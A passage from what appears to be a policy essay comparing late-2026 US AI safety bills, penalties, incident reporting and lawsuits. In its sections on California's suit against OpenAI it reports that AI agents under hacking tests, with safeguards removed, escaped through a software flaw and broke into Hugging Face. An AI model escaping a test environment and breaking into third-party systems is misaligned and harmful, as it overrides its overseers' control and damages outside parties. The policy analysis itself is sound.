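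Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act a day earlier (Targeted News Service). Anthropic had been circulating a fourth bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes that bill.

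| Proposal | What the government could demand | What it could stop | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Checks by independent verifiers, but no binding federal safety standards | Dangerous models | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Checks by independent verifiers, and approval before release | Any advanced model without approval | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Release of an unacceptably dangerous model; emergency halts | Remain |
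| Anthropic's bill, as leaked | Evaluation by outsiders who need no licence | A model, if officials show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the passage. Its proposal to make the government go to court first would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the government would have to prove its case before acting, possibly while the model was still running. The July FRONTIER Act instead let the secretary act first and justify the decision afterwards, which seems the better design for a danger that could unfold within hours.

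The SAFE AI Act draft is the most demanding of the four. It would let the government's testing centre make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and Hashim and colleagues conclude that this amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft's main weakness is that, although the emergency powers would start almost at once, most other measures would take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

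None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which should help, though Trump could still veto a bill. Some Republicans are also interested. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

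### Who enforces the law

*Check Before Launch*, by the centrist think tank Third Way, sets out two strong ways to vet models. The government's testing centre can vet them, as in the draft SAFE AI Act, or the government can license private verifiers to do so, as in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts.

Private verifiers could hire faster and pay more than a government office, but they would bring back the problem of companies choosing and paying their own examiners. Companies would still have hired the verifiers under the July FRONTIER Act, though Congress's auditors would have reported each year on the verifiers' independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster to set up and more independent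 than a new industry of assessors.

That argument is persuasive only if the government funds the work. The same critique warns that a requirement to test before release is limited by the testing centre's capacity, and the centre has $10 million a year. The July bill gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, objects that the bill created this position in a single line among the definitions, even though the Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write the main rules. Legislators who want the duties carried out should put the office's staff, budget and hiring powers in the same bill.

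### Setting the penalties

A fixed fine that would ruin a small company may be negligible for a large one. The table shows the most that a hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could pay under each text.

| Law or bill | Maximum | Cost to this developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 26 minutes of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July version: ordinary breach | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million for one breach lasting a month |
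| FRONTIER Act, July version: defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | About 18 percent of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $600 million |

Even a fine of $10 million a day might not stop a company that expected to win the market by releasing first, which is probably why the July bill also made wilful defiance a crime. A law also needs small penalties, or officials will hesitate to enforce it when a company files a report late. Daily fines work well for such violations because the total starts low and grows until the company complies.

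### Keeping companies talking

The greatest loss from a new law could be that companies stop giving testers informal warnings. The July FRONTIER Act would have made this worse by letting state attorneys general receive companies' incident reports, if they chose to, and sue over breaches. An engineer's frank account of a failure would then have gone directly to someone who could sue the company.

Under a well-tested American system, pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for it, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Under a similar AI law, companies could send early reports to the government's testing institute, while a separate office handled enforcement. Companies would lose their protection from penalties if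 they hid or repeated a failure.

Anonymous reporting works less well for AI than for aviation, because a report from one of six companies is easy to trace. Employees therefore need protection too. SB 53 provides some, and the June federal draft would have extended such rules nationally, but Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists no equivalent. Legislators have good reason to restore those protections, because OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute that involved contacts with METR.

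### The case against legislating early

The most serious objection is that lawmakers will write outdated rules into law. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verifiers, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with". The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because it came within months of SB 53 taking effect and fitted the state definitions of a safety incident badly.

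Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the duty in the statute and the technical details in rules that officials can change. Europe can revise its code without amending the Act. The July FRONTIER Act also left much of the detail to a regulator, but it let the regulator only raise the thresholds for coverage, not lower them. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with less computing power, the model could fall outside the law, and only Congress could lower the threshold.

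Burdens on small firms are easier to avoid. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would not be a large developer under SB 53 or the July bill. But the July bill's definition of a frontier model counts the computing used in the original training as well as in any substantial modification, so a small company that heavily modified another company's large open-weight model might be covered. The regulator would have had to define carefully when such companies were covered.

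The federal government also already influences model releases without a statute. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and in July the administration gave it "the green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios. The Center for American Progress cites the Axios report as evidence of government approval in practice. Five Democratic senators complained in August of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026). A statute could at least require written reasons and give companies a way to appeal. Under the July FRONTIER Act, federal officials could have restricted a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act itself, although an administration could still have cited another ground, such as export control.

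#### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Opponents of regulation can also cite the companies' own support for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in November that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

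David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has a reasonable basis in Stigler's theory, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new rival cannot. But the waiting period would most burden companies that are using their best models to build better ones, including Anthropic. Exempting smaller developers from the law would also remove much of the advantage that Sacks fears.

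Capture is a more plausible worry about the bill that Anthropic circulated in October. The bill would have allowed unlicensed evaluators, set a high threshold for government action and removed some state laws, all of which would have helped large developers, including Anthropic. Officials can accept a company's support for regulation and still check whom each clause helps. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff reached the opposite conclusion to Sacks, arguing that Congress had already let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

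### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can sometimes hold a company to account without creating an AI regulator. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

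When a court decides whether a company was careless, the central question is often whether the harm was foreseeable. California can point out that OpenAI was testing hacking ability with standard safety measures removed, and that the company later concluded that its public guardrails would have flagged the behaviour. OpenAI can answer that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. A judge can decide between these arguments using general principles of law, without a statute that defines a frontier model.

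A lawsuit can also produce evidence that a partner could not get. Investigators from METR and Redwood worked within limits that OpenAI set. If the case goes ahead, California can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over logs and emails, and can question its staff under oath.

But California filed the suit four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models involved. Courts also mostly act after harm. According to Lau and colleagues, Florida has tried to use the courts earlier, by seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A judge who granted that request would have to decide which guardrails were good enough, with far less technical help than a regulator has.

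The SAFE AI Act draft would make such cases easier by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would then probably have a clear claim of its own. The threat of such claims could push companies to take precautions that no regulator had thought of, but only if those companies expected to be caught and had enough money to pay damages.

### When a broken promise breaks the law

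Even a voluntary promise can have legal force if a company uses it to win customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC needs to show that the company made a claim or left something out in a way likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably, and that this mattered to the customer's choice.

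Suppose a company tells business customers that an independent auditor has checked the controls on all its models, as the accord requires. If the auditor has checked only one model, the statement is false, and a hospital choosing between two suppliers could well have relied on it. The offence would be the false claim in the company's sales material, so the FTC would not need to enforce the accord itself.

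A missed promise is harder to punish. A company that said it would hire an auditor by December but failed to find one may have been unlucky. Officials would have a better case if internal emails showed that the company never meant to hire one, or if it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. The case would be weaker still if the promise appeared only in a document for the White House, since customers may never have seen it.

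The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It normally obtains an order binding the company's future conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. In 2011, for example, the commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the next year it bound the company to an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The process took eight years, but it turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty backed by financial penalties.

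The FTC might be reluctant to embarrass companies whose accord the president signed, but state attorneys general can act without the FTC under their own consumer protection laws. California's law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of customers a company misled. A false safety claim to 100,000 subscribers could in theory bring a penalty of $250 million. California's SB 53 also bans large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, so the state's attorney general can act on such a statement without showing that it misled a customer.
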